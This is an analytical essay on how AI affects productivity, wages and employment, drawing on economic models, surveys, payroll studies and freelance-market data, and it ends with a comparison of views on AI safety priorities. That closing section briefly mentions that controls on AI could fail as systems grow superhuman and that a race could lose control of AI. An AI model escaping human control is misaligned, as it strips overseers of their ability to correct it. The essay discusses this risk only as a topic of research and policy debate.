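The arithmetic so far concerns how much people produce. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of quality, in which one failed step ruins the result. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a job has 20 steps and each succeeds independently 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time.

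In this model, better AI makes a careful person more valuable, as long as AI cannot do that person's step too. Suppose AI does 19 of the 20 steps and a person does the last. If the AI gets each step right 95% of the time, raising the person's success rate from 95% to 99% increases the job's chance of success by 1.5 percentage points. If the AI gets each step right 99% of the time, the same improvement adds 3.3 points.

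*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that automation gives people more time for their remaining tasks. For example, a worker might spend two hours on each of four tasks, where the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it and the value of the job is the four qualities multiplied together. If AI takes over two tasks, the worker can spend four hours on each of the others and do them twice as well. Even if the AI does its tasks only 70% as well as the worker did, the job's value nearly doubles (0.7 × 0.7 × 2 × 2 = 1.96). Assuming that quality is proportional to time is generous, since a second hour spent checking a prescription will rarely be as useful as the first.

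Many studies estimate an occupation's exposure, meaning how much of it AI could do or speed up, by adding up its tasks one by one. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such measures overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other. Radiology fits their argument, since radiologists not only read scans but also compare them with patients' histories, decide what is urgent and sign reports. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that there are now more than 500 approved AI imaging products and a shortage of radiologists. But an ageing population has increased the demand for scans, so the shortage is not clear evidence that AI made radiologists more valuable.

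Pay also depends on which tasks are automated. Gans describes an accounting clerk whose routine bookkeeping is taken over by software, leaving unusual cases and conversations with clients. Fewer people can do that work, so wages may rise while employment falls. If AI instead took over the hardest part of a job, more people could do the rest, so wages might fall while employment rises.

### Why the last task can go suddenly

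In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas explains why the number of tasks in a job matters. Suppose it costs a firm $10 million to automate one task. If the job has 19 other tasks that still need a person, the firm has to keep paying that person. If it is the last task that needs a person, automating it saves the whole wage, so the firm has a much stronger reason to spend the money. A long-haul truck driver mostly does one thing, while a management consultant does research, analysis, presentations and client conversations. Imas therefore thinks the driver may be at greater risk of being replaced, although standard measures rate the consultant as more exposed to AI.

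One reader of the essay, however, concluded that consultants and others in complicated jobs could become steadily more valuable and then lose their jobs all at once, if employers wait until only one task is left to automate.

The size of the firm matters too. A fixed cost of $10 million comes to $2,000 per employee if 5,000 employees do the same job, but $2 million per employee if only five do. In *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, Ben Lorica (2026) interviews Neil Thompson of MIT, who argues that such costs favour large firms.

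How much AI a job uses also depends on the order of its tasks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that AI tends to do consecutive steps, and that jobs use less AI when the steps it could do are scattered. The likely reason is that each handover between AI and a person takes time. Employers could reduce that time by reordering the work, so the current order protects jobs only temporarily.

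### Acemoglu's estimate of a small gain

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics that year, estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. As *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains, the calculation multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average saving in cost. It needs four inputs:

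| Input | Figure | Basis | Overtaken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 20% | A 2023 assessment of language models | Yes, agents can do much more |
| Part of it worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision | Probably, because firms can now use general-purpose models |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | Experiments with GPT-3 and ChatGPT-3.5 | Probably, because models are far better |
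| Labour's share of costs | About 53% | Economic statistics | No |

Multiplying the four gives 0.66%. If AI could instead do 40% of the work, firms found half of that worth automating, and doing so saved 50% of the labour costs, the result would be about 5%. These hypothetical inputs show how sensitive the estimate is. Better measurements are hard to find. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with Anthropic's late-2025 data on time savings, which suggest larger gains. But Claude itself estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and people may mainly give it tasks it does well.

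Acemoglu's method gives nearly the same result here as the bottleneck formula. Saving 0.66% of costs lets an economy produce 1 ÷ (1 − 0.0066) times as much from the same resources, which is also a gain of 0.66%. His estimate is small mainly because he expected AI to save little.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu left out the most important effects, and suggests that using more computing in research could double productivity growth. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Acemoglu said that large gains from automation are possible but harder to achieve than people assume. He thought AI would help most by letting workers do things they could not do before. The data cannot yet settle the argument. Syverson (2026) writes that we cannot yet be certain whether AI is affecting productivity across the economy.

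### Models in which AI can do all the essential work

Restrepo starts from the same theory of tasks, which he and Acemoglu developed together, but models a much later time, when computing is abundant and can do all valuable work. This scenario does not require superintelligence, which he defines separately as AI that improves itself until it far exceeds people.

In this model, work is a bottleneck if it must expand for the economy to keep growing and becomes ever more expensive if it doesn't. Restrepo's examples include growing food, producing energy, moving goods and doing science. If people alone did one of these, their output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the price of their work would rise until it was worth using computing there too. People might keep work that isn't a bottleneck, and his examples include hospitality, crafts, customer support and academic economics.

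Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that some work may have no equivalent in computing, such as athletics, which people watch partly to see human effort. They also think automating work could remain too expensive long after AI can do it. They cite the computer vision study behind Acemoglu's 23%, which found that people would stay cheaper at many tasks for decades even if the cost of computer vision halved every year. That study is weaker evidence about general-purpose AI, because one model can do many tasks and firms don't have to build a new system for each.

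Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People will always have some work if there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, but AI will eventually do everything if the brain's capacity limits that complexity. They doubt that new jobs would prevent this, because new jobs recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for AI, for instance, means deciding what you want, typing a request, reading the answer and judging it.

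Their model also shows that wages can collapse before AI can do everything, which the simple bottleneck formula misses. This happens when:

share of tasks machines can do > capital ÷ (capital + labour)

In the model, one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital and one of labour, so there are enough machines for every task they could do until those tasks exceed 82% of the total. Above that threshold, people who have lost other work do some of the tasks machines could do, and their pay falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work. With nine units of capital, the threshold would be 90%, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

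When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages in the simulations keep rising. When full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In the last scenario, a sudden burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse at first but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. These timings come from illustrative assumptions and are not forecasts, but the last scenario seems a reasonable picture of AI that quickly learns desk work while robots lag behind.

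### Work that needs hands or presence

Dingel and Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. The other 63% require someone to be present at least some of the time, though not always for manual work.

OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) says that AI cannot currently install wiring, repair a pipe, replace a roof, or cook and serve a meal. Robots do more where a company can choose or control the setting. Imas reports that Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics run driverless trucks commercially on limited routes, and that some firms outside the United States run warehouses around the clock with very few people. Engineers design those warehouses for machines from the start, unlike the kitchens where plumbers work.

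The price of a robot may be less of an obstacle than its abilities. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid home robot, at $20,000. If such a robot lasted three years and worked 2,000 hours a year, it would cost about $3.30 an hour before electricity and repairs. If it worked at a quarter of a person's speed, it would do an hour's worth of human work for about $13, which is less than many American wages. But 1X planned to have remote human operators guide Neo through chores it did not know, so a customer might still be paying for human labour.

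Building the robots would also take time. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, most of them far less versatile than a home robot would need to be. In an economy with 148 million jobs, 63% is about 93 million. At one robot per job, making enough would take over 170 years at the 2024 rate, or less than eight if production doubled every year. Robots can work several shifts, so fewer would be needed, but they would also have to be able to do the jobs. On these figures, robots are unlikely to replace most manual workers within a few years, though the delay need not last decades.

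### Jobs that people keep for people

Some tasks stay with people even though AI can do them. Court reporters have some of the highest AI exposure scores of any occupation, but *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a report for OpenAI, notes that in most jurisdictions the law still requires a person to certify each transcript. Other work needs someone who can take responsibility for mistakes. In teaching and care, the relationship may be much of what people are paying for.

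A legal requirement can protect an occupation without protecting many of the people in it. If certifying transcripts takes 5% of a court reporter's time and AI does the rest, one reporter can certify what 20 used to produce. Unless courts want many more transcripts, they no longer need most of the reporters. Richmond says the same could happen to lawyers.

People's preference for human workers may also weaken. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that is as skilled as the world's best, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He doubts that many people would still insist on a human. He treats the missing human touch as something that enough computing power could make up for. This is plausible for a patient who mainly wants to feel less anxious, but less so for one who wants another person to understand them.

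Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to keep for people, such as that of priests and judges. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Few people are priests or judges, so society would have to reserve many other jobs, and customers or taxpayers would have to accept the extra cost.

### OpenAI's map of occupations

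Richmond's framework sorts 921 occupations, covering about 148 million American jobs, by whether AI can do much of the work, whether a person is still needed, and whether lower prices would increase demand enough to offset the labour saved. The table also shows how much of each group's working time is spent on exposed tasks, and how much on exposed tasks for which people already use ChatGPT.

| Group | Share of jobs | Time on exposed tasks | Already reflected in ChatGPT use | Examples |
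|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders |
| Will reorganise, perhaps with fewer workers | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | Lawyers, accountants, financial analysts |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | Tutors, mental-health counsellors, personal financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | Electricians, roofers, construction labourers |

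Richmond stresses that these are not forecasts of job losses. Only the first group, about 27 million jobs, combines high exposure with little need for a person and too little extra demand. The first two groups together make up 42% of jobs, so most jobs would remain even if both groups disappeared. But these groups describe the near term, and Richmond expects that better robots or changing preferences could alter them.

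The percentages also make the groupings look more certain than they are. The exposure scores come from the 2023 assessment that Acemoglu used. A language model, GPT-5.4, classified each occupation by whether it needs a person, and OpenAI's models also estimated how demand would respond if prices fell by 10%. AI might cut prices by much more, and Richmond acknowledges that a dramatic fall in costs could overwhelm the extra demand. Individual occupations are also hard to place. OpenAI's summary gives software developers as an example of jobs that will reorganise, while Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) and Morningstar's *Even OpenAI’s top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* put them among the jobs that could grow.

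How a job is classified can depend heavily on what counts as needing a person. For example, Richmond says AI may already be able to do almost everything an online customer service representative does, though many customers prefer to talk to a human. The framework leaves out that preference. Counting it would move some jobs out of the first group, at least until companies found out how much customers would pay to talk to a human.

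### What would remove the remaining bottlenecks

For bookkeeping, data entry and much other desk work, greater reliability might be enough. Liang's model can be used to estimate how often someone has to check the AI's work. Suppose an employer wants an 80% chance that the AI reaches the next check without a mistake. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, someone has to check every four steps. At 99% they can check every 22 steps, and at 99.9% every 223. Liang cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's observation that each tenfold cut in errors takes about the same engineering effort. An AI could therefore take over far more of a bookkeeper's job without getting any better at difficult accounting problems.

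Automating work like wiring a house or helping a patient out of bed requires better robots, and many more of them. It doesn't require intelligence far beyond that of ordinary people, since they already do this work. Working out what a client really wants is harder to classify, but good professionals do it, so human-level AI should be able to do it if it can get the same information.

By this reasoning, hardly any existing job needs superintelligence, since people already do all of them. Superintelligence could still speed up automation by designing cheaper robots. It might also be needed to make an AI therapist so good that patients stop wanting a human one.

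A legal requirement for a person's signature would remain however much AI improved, although a legislature could repeal it at any time. Customers who prefer human waiters may change their minds if robot service halves the price of a meal. Professional sport is probably safer from automation, because spectators want to watch people compete, even if a machine can outrun every sprinter.

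## How far AI use has changed work and employment

By May 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024. (Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video on request.) Employment had changed far less. In a large sample of payroll records, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was still growing, and the clearest losses were among people in their early twenties. Economists disagree about whether AI caused those losses.

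### Who uses AI, and for which tasks

The 45% comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which used an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. In four rounds of the survey, from August 2025 to May 2026, nearly 14,000 workers reported which parts of their work they used AI for. The US government's database of occupations lists roughly 2,000 activities, too many to ask each person about, so the survey showed each worker the ten most important ones for their occupation. Workers selected the activities they did, 4.7 on average, and those who used AI then selected the ones they regularly used it for.

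Bick and colleagues call AI use at work "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five used AI. Use ranged from 87% of computer and information research scientists to 8% of receptionists and 5% of animal caretakers. But fewer than 3% of tasks had a majority of AI users, and the highest rate for any task was 61%, for reading documents for technical information. Nobody in the survey reported using AI to drive a truck or collect samples from patients.

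The paper also gives a simple formula for what such use adds to the economy:

gain in output = sum over all tasks of (task's share of all work × share of workers using AI for it × gain when they do)

The published distribution implies that workers use AI for roughly a fifth of their tasks. If AI made them a hypothetical 25% more productive at those tasks, output would rise by about 5%. Output would rise by the same amount if AI doubled productivity but people used it for only one task in twenty, or if it raised productivity by 5% on every task. We therefore can't tell from a modest overall gain whether AI is weak or just rarely used.

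The survey records whether people use AI for a task, not how much of the task it does, so it can't separate automation from augmentation. It also misses AI that people don't notice, such as writing suggestions built into other software. Among people who use AI at work, average weekly hours of use have been flat since late 2024, so the growth has come mainly from new users. According to the trade publication TechInformed, researchers using a US Census Bureau survey found that 57% of firms that used AI did so in only one to three business functions, such as marketing or IT.

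People may use AI for more of their work even if the models stop improving. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a short summary by the same economists, reports that people with at least six months' experience of AI used it for more of their tasks than people with less experience. They may have learned what it was good for, but people who were keen on AI would also have started earlier.

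### Why chat logs give a different picture

AI companies analyze records of conversations to study how people use their products. Bick and colleagues compared their own survey with published data from such studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the software that sorts the conversations. If a lawyer drafting a contract and a scientist writing up results both ask a chatbot to tidy up a few paragraphs, the software files both requests under editing, because it usually doesn't have the user's occupation. It put more than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that the government database assigns to occupations with only 2.4% of workers. The ten largest tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in the chat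 data and 22% in the survey.

The two methods would disagree even if the sorting were perfect, because a programmer who starts a hundred conversations a week counts a hundred times in the logs and once in the survey. Logs are better for studying heavy users, but they contain nothing about people who don't use AI. They can still suggest that AI use is shallow. In a Google study of 15 million Gemini interactions, people used AI for a median of 21% of the tasks in occupations that had adopted it, according to LeadDev's *What 15 million Gemini conversations tell us about AI at work* (2026).

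Unlike the survey, Anthropic's Economic Index can use logs to sort use of Claude into automation, where the user hands over a whole task, and augmentation, where the user doesn't. These labels describe conversations, and the effect on a job may be different. A translator who has Claude write a first draft and then spends the afternoon improving it may count as automating, despite still doing much of the work.

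Most research on AI and employment classifies occupations by their exposure to AI because data on actual use have been scarce, but the survey shows that exposure can be a poor guide to use. Depending on the measure, exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations. Medical secretaries and administrative assistants had a predicted rate of use of 61% but an actual rate of 16.8%, while laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI about twice as much as predicted. Random errors in these predictions make a real effect on employment harder to detect. But clerical occupations tend to have high exposure and low use, so if clerical jobs are disappearing for some other reason, researchers who rely on exposure may wrongly attribute the losses to AI.

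### Early-career workers

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from the payroll records of ADP, which handles pay for about one in six American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that after ChatGPT appeared, employment in occupations exposed to AI fell among early-career workers but not among older ones. *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, extends that study with newer data.

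The sample consists of 25,000 firms that used ADP throughout the five years to April 2026. They had 4.6 million workers with a recorded occupation in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers divided more than 730 occupations into five groups by exposure and tracked employment in each. These are the annual growth rates since ChatGPT's release:

| Workers | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
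|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Aged 22 to 25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |

By April 2026, these rates add up to a fall in employment of about 12% for young workers in the most exposed occupations and a rise of about 7% for those in the least exposed. The number of young software developers and customer service workers fell, while the number of young home health aides grew. There were fainter signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34.

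Losses on this scale would hardly show up in total employment. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample, and the most exposed occupations made up 38.3%. If young people were spread across occupations like everyone else, fewer than 3% of workers were both young and in the most exposed group. Closing the gap between the two groups of young workers would raise total employment by only about 0.5%, so a study of the whole labour market could find almost no effect even if AI had caused the entire gap.

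The sample also leaves out firms that opened or closed during the five years. This stops changes in ADP's list of clients from distorting the results, but it also leaves out hiring by new firms, such as a start-up that hired fifty young programmers in 2024. If AI is moving work from old firms to new ones, the figures overstate the loss of jobs for young people.

The Stanford researchers then used the March 2026 edition of Anthropic's index. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations where automation made up a larger share of AI use. They found no clear pattern for augmentation. This is what we would expect if AI were replacing junior staff. The link is worth following up, but it is weak evidence on its own, for two reasons. First, if all use were either automation or augmentation, occupations with a larger share of one would have a smaller share of the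 other, so a pattern in one would appear in reverse in the other. The contrast presumably depends on use that fits neither category. Second, the index has to match conversations to occupations, which is the step Bick and colleagues found unreliable.

### Whether AI caused the fall

ChatGPT was released in late 2022, when the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly and technology companies were starting to reverse their pandemic hiring. The easiest way for a firm to shrink is to stop recruiting, which hurts young people first. So the decline in young people's job prospects doesn't by itself point to AI as the cause.

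*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* still finds the pattern after controlling for interest rates and remote work, and after excluding the technology industry, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Earlier over-hiring is harder to rule out as an explanation. A firm with 100 junior programmers in 2019, 140 in November 2022 and 115 in 2026 would have 18% fewer than when ChatGPT appeared, but still more than before the pandemic. The sample in the 2026 update begins in spring 2021, so it can't show whether employment in 2022 was unusually high.

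Another approach is to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, since interest rates affect both. The Stanford review describes two such studies, which reach different conclusions. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger (2026), using American résumés and job advertisements, found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to firms that did not, while senior employment barely changed. Firms that adopted AI may also have over-hired more, which could explain some of the fall. But they also found that employers were removing AI-exposed tasks from advertisements for junior jobs, which over-hiring would not explain.

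In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2026) found the same difference between younger and older workers, but changes in a firm's employment were unrelated to whether it encouraged staff to use AI. If a firm's own use of AI were reducing young people's employment, the job losses should be larger where managers promoted it, so this finding is the most direct evidence against the AI explanation. However, encouragement doesn't guarantee use, and employees at other firms may use AI anyway. A firm might also stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work in two years, in which case AI would reduce employment there before the firm used it.

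Remote work is the main rival explanation. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler (2026) found that it could account for the falling share of junior hires in jobs exposed to AI, which conflicts with the result in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. Jobs that AI can do are mostly done on a computer, and many of the people who do them can work from home. Because of this overlap, the results may depend heavily on how each study measures AI exposure and remote work.

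The timing also raises doubts about whether AI is the cause. Tucker (2026) found that early-career hiring in industries exposed to AI fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, but that some of the decline may have started earlier. Few firms could have reorganised around a new chatbot within weeks, so an immediate fall probably has another cause. AI is a more plausible cause of losses that grow as the models improve, and the Stanford researchers report that the pattern has intensified since 2025.

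Studies of the whole labour market have mostly found little effect of AI on employment. The Budget Lab at Yale (2026) used the government's monthly household survey, which includes people at new firms, and found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment. A follow-up that adjusted for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations found no relationship. Using data up to 2024, Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis (2026) found that employment grew in more exposed sectors. These findings are consistent with the ADP figures, because losses among so few workers would barely change the totals.

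TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, an advocacy group's review of 28 widely cited publications, counts 13 that find or forecast significant job losses, 13 that find the outcome unclear and two that expect new jobs to make up for the losses. Layoff announcements are a poor guide to whether AI caused the cuts. TechEquity says companies cut staff to correct over-hiring during the pandemic or to impress investors, then blame AI. Chief executives who hired too many people have an obvious reason to do so. Payroll studies avoid this problem by counting jobs and ignoring the reasons employers give.

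In a poll of 1,250 employed adults, about 3% had lost a job because of AI and 6% had moved into a role that AI created, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). The poll included only people with jobs, so the 3% leaves out anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still looking for another.

### Freelance work as an early case

Effects should appear sooner in freelance markets, because clients can stop hiring freelancers without having to dismiss anyone. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes an analysis of 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023. After ChatGPT's release, postings for work that was easy to automate fell relative to those for manual work, and postings for writing fell by 30%. Effects on freelancers were smaller at first. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports a 2% fall in contracts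 and a 5% fall in earnings for freelancers in exposed occupations. Another early study, which the Oxford Internet Institute summarises, found that demand fell for skills that AI could replace but rose for freelance work as a whole.

The decline has since broadened on Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures from the data company Vollna. In 2025, new projects fell in 11 of 12 categories, with drops of 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Upwork's managers told investors that AI was reducing contracts worth $500 or less.

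This happened while AI agents were failing nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The two findings are compatible because the index leaves out most writing and requires AI's work to meet a professional's standard. A shop owner who used to pay $80 for product descriptions may be happy with slightly worse ones from a chatbot. Freelancers can also lose income to AI that can't do their whole job when the client does the rest.

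Upwork has problems other than AI. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that the company cut its forecast for 2026 revenue from $760–790 million to $730–750 million. It expected faster automation and no improvement in the labour market, and it was also getting fewer new clients because of changes to Google's search engine.

In November 2026 Upwork and OpenAI published a joint study, *Work at the Frontier*, which gives a more positive account. Both companies have an interest in the result, since OpenAI sells AI and Upwork takes a share of what freelancers earn. They found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed budgets for AI-related projects were about 52% higher than for other projects of the same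 kind posted in the same month, but hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. It also reports that freelancers on hourly AI-related contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Clients seem to be buying more work rather than paying higher rates.

Comparing AI-related postings with other postings also misses work that clients stopped posting because they now do it themselves. Upwork figures reported by Huxiu show that contracts in generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year, while average income per contract fell 13%. Total spending on that work would therefore have grown by about 65%, even as the overall market shrank.

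*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, by Siddiq and Zhang (2026) of the University of California, Los Angeles, provides independent evidence. It followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. The researchers built a model that used each freelancer's profile, record and price to predict how many contracts they would get, and measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. They then compared how those contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in kinds of work more and less exposed to AI.

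In the work most exposed to AI, the importance of skills, education, experience and reputation fell by about 7.8% relative to work with no exposure, and the importance of price rose by about 1.1%. Both effects grew over time, and clients moved towards cheaper freelancers. These changes are small, but the study may have missed the freelancers who did worst because it could not include anyone who had closed their account. Clients on Upwork appear to have become slightly less willing to pay for quality, perhaps because AI has made freelancers' work more alike. This matters for Gans and Goldfarb's argument that better AI makes a careful person more valuable.

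### Twelve signs of transformation

The Stanford lab also tracks 12 indicators of what it calls transformation, meaning explosive economic growth driven by AI. For that to happen, machines would have to replace labour so well that adding more machines could drive growth by itself. In May 2026, seven indicators showed no evidence of transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence.

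Capital's share of income, one of the two indicators rated "strong", would approach 100% in such an economy. Its rating reflects a rise that began long before generative AI. Computing and related equipment counts as mild evidence because its share of business equipment has recovered to its early-2000s level. Total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital can't explain, shows no break from recent years.

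The seven blank indicators are weak evidence about jobs, because AI could take over a third of office work and raise output by several percent without causing explosive growth. They are more useful for ruling out the most dramatic forecasts for early 2026 than for detecting ordinary automation.

### What slow change in employment can show

Employment would change slowly if AI could not yet do much useful work, but also if AI could do a great deal and firms were still in the early-adoption stage of Narayanan and Kapoor's model. Even a firm that knew it needed 20% fewer people might shrink just by not replacing people who leave. If 10% of its staff left each year, that would take about two years.

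A third possibility is that AI is making workers much more productive but extra demand is keeping them employed. This would show up in sales and prices, but most of the employment studies measure only jobs.

The most likely explanation differs between kinds of work. The ADP figures end in April 2026, when the best model completed only about 4% of the Remote Labor Index's projects, so AI's weak capability is probably enough to explain why firms still employed animators and architects. It is a worse explanation for why they still employed people to produce office documents, since in December 2025 GPT-5.2 had already matched or beaten professionals in most of GDPval's comparisons. The much stronger models of autumn 2026 came too late to affect any of these employment figures.

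Better data could separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | If AI is too weak | If firms are slow to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker at firms that use AI for most tasks | Little higher than at similar firms | Much higher, but few such firms exist |
| New firms built around AI | Need about as many staff for the same sales | Need far fewer |
| A trial that gives random teams the best agents, training and freedom to reorganise | Small gains | Large gains within months |
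| Release of a much better model | Heavy users' output rises soon afterwards | Little change until firms reorganise |

The randomized trial would be the most convincing, because firms that choose to use AI heavily are probably better managed to begin with. Bick and colleagues' results suggest that such a trial is feasible, since most occupations still include many people who don't use AI and could serve as a comparison. Researchers could learn almost as much by linking firms' spending on AI agents to their payrolls, sales and prices, and by including firms founded since 2022. AI companies have the spending records and payroll companies have the employment records, so both would need to cooperate.

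## How the views differ on safety priorities

The five views disagree more about which safety measures should come first than about which are useful. Few of their supporters have published a full ranking, so some entries in this table are inferences from the danger each view describes.

| View | Alignment research | Safeguards against misuse | Societal resilience | Income and political influence | Limits on automated AI research |
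|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many AI services | First, for services in combination | High | Medium | Low | Low, but limits on open-ended agents |
| Change at the pace of institutions | Medium | High | First | Medium | Low, but no secrecy |
| Danger from systems short of superintelligence | First | First | High | Low | Medium |
| Lost work means lost power | Medium | Low | High | First | Medium |
| Superintelligence first or soon after | First | High | Medium | Low | First |

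Drexler would give alignment research a high priority even though his model does not need a superintelligent agent. According to Ngo's summary in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Drexler wants safety researchers to study which combinations of designs, tasks and selection pressures could make services behave dangerously, and how to specify a task so it stays bounded. He expects this to take continual adjustment rather than one solution found before a deadline. He also thinks AI services could make it much easier to stop people from building open-ended agents, if governments had the political will.

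Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automated AI research would lead to superintelligence, but they still want governments to watch for it. They say so in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Asterisk essay written with Nicholas Carlini and three authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress then speeds up dramatically. All six agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, that alignment is unsolved and worth funding, and that nobody should rely on it as the only defence. They disagree about much stronger systems. The *AI 2027* authors expect other ways of controlling AI to fail as it becomes increasingly superhuman, which would make alignment essential.

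People who worry mainly about lost work have a different reason for not putting alignment first, which is that even perfectly obedient AI would let its owners do without workers. They might still favor limits on automated AI research, because slower progress would give voters and legislators more time to protect incomes.

People who expect superintelligence soon worry more about the speed of AI development than about income protection, because they think mass unemployment would be brief or would never happen. 80,000 Hours calls widespread unemployment a serious possibility but thinks that focusing on it misses "an even bigger story". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that if the United States races China to human-level AI, it could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI. They want the United States to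 work on safety both alone and with other countries. Cooperation matters because a country that limited automated research on its own might fall behind one that didn't.

### How a forecast becomes a priority

80,000 Hours ranks the challenges of advanced AI as the world's most pressing problems because of their scale, their urgency and how few people work on them, which it estimates at a few thousand. The comparison between two kinds of safety work can be written as:

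expected harm avoided = chance of the harm × size of the harm × share of that chance the work removes

Neglect affects the last term, because the first people to work on a problem can usually pick the most useful projects.

Ngo argued that technical researchers should concentrate on unified agents with open-ended goals, which he thought more likely to cause a catastrophe than a superintelligence made of services. By his reasoning, cutting a 50% risk by 10% is better than cutting a 5% risk by 90%, because it removes 5 percentage points of risk rather than 4.5. He allowed for an exception if research on the smaller risk was much more tractable.

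His percentages are only illustrations, and a small change in them would reverse the result. If the work cut the larger risk by 8% instead of 10%, it would remove four percentage points, less than the alternative would. The table applies the same method to superintelligence and to systems short of it, assuming that both kinds of work cost the same.

| Assumptions | Work on superintelligence | Near-term work | Better choice |
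|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo's numbers | 10% of 50 = 5 | 90% of 5 = 4.5 | Superintelligence |
| Most research on future systems turns out to be useless | 2% of 50 = 1 | 90% of 5 = 4.5 | Near-term |
| Superintelligence is less risky, and near-term work is harder | 10% of 20 = 2 | 50% of 5 = 2.5 | Near-term |
| Near-term work also cuts the later risk by 2% | 10% of 50 = 5 | 4.5 + 2% of 50 = 5.5 | Near-term |
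| The near-term harm is a tenth as bad | 10% of 50 = 5 | 4.5 ÷ 10 = 0.45 | Superintelligence |

The size of the harm can easily outweigh every other factor. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations would consider extinction far more than ten times as bad as a catastrophe that people recover from. That is a value judgement, which forecasting cannot settle.

A funder can also support both. Suppose the first $100 million spent on superintelligence removes five points of risk and the next $100 million removes two, because the best projects are already funded. Near-term work that removes 4.5 points is then the better use of the second $100 million, even on Ngo's numbers.

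AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor label some risks "speculative" and then give them less priority. The objection is partly right, because being unsure about a risk is no reason to treat it as zero. But people are also unsure whether research on systems nobody has built would reduce the risk at all, and that is a good reason to expect less from such research.

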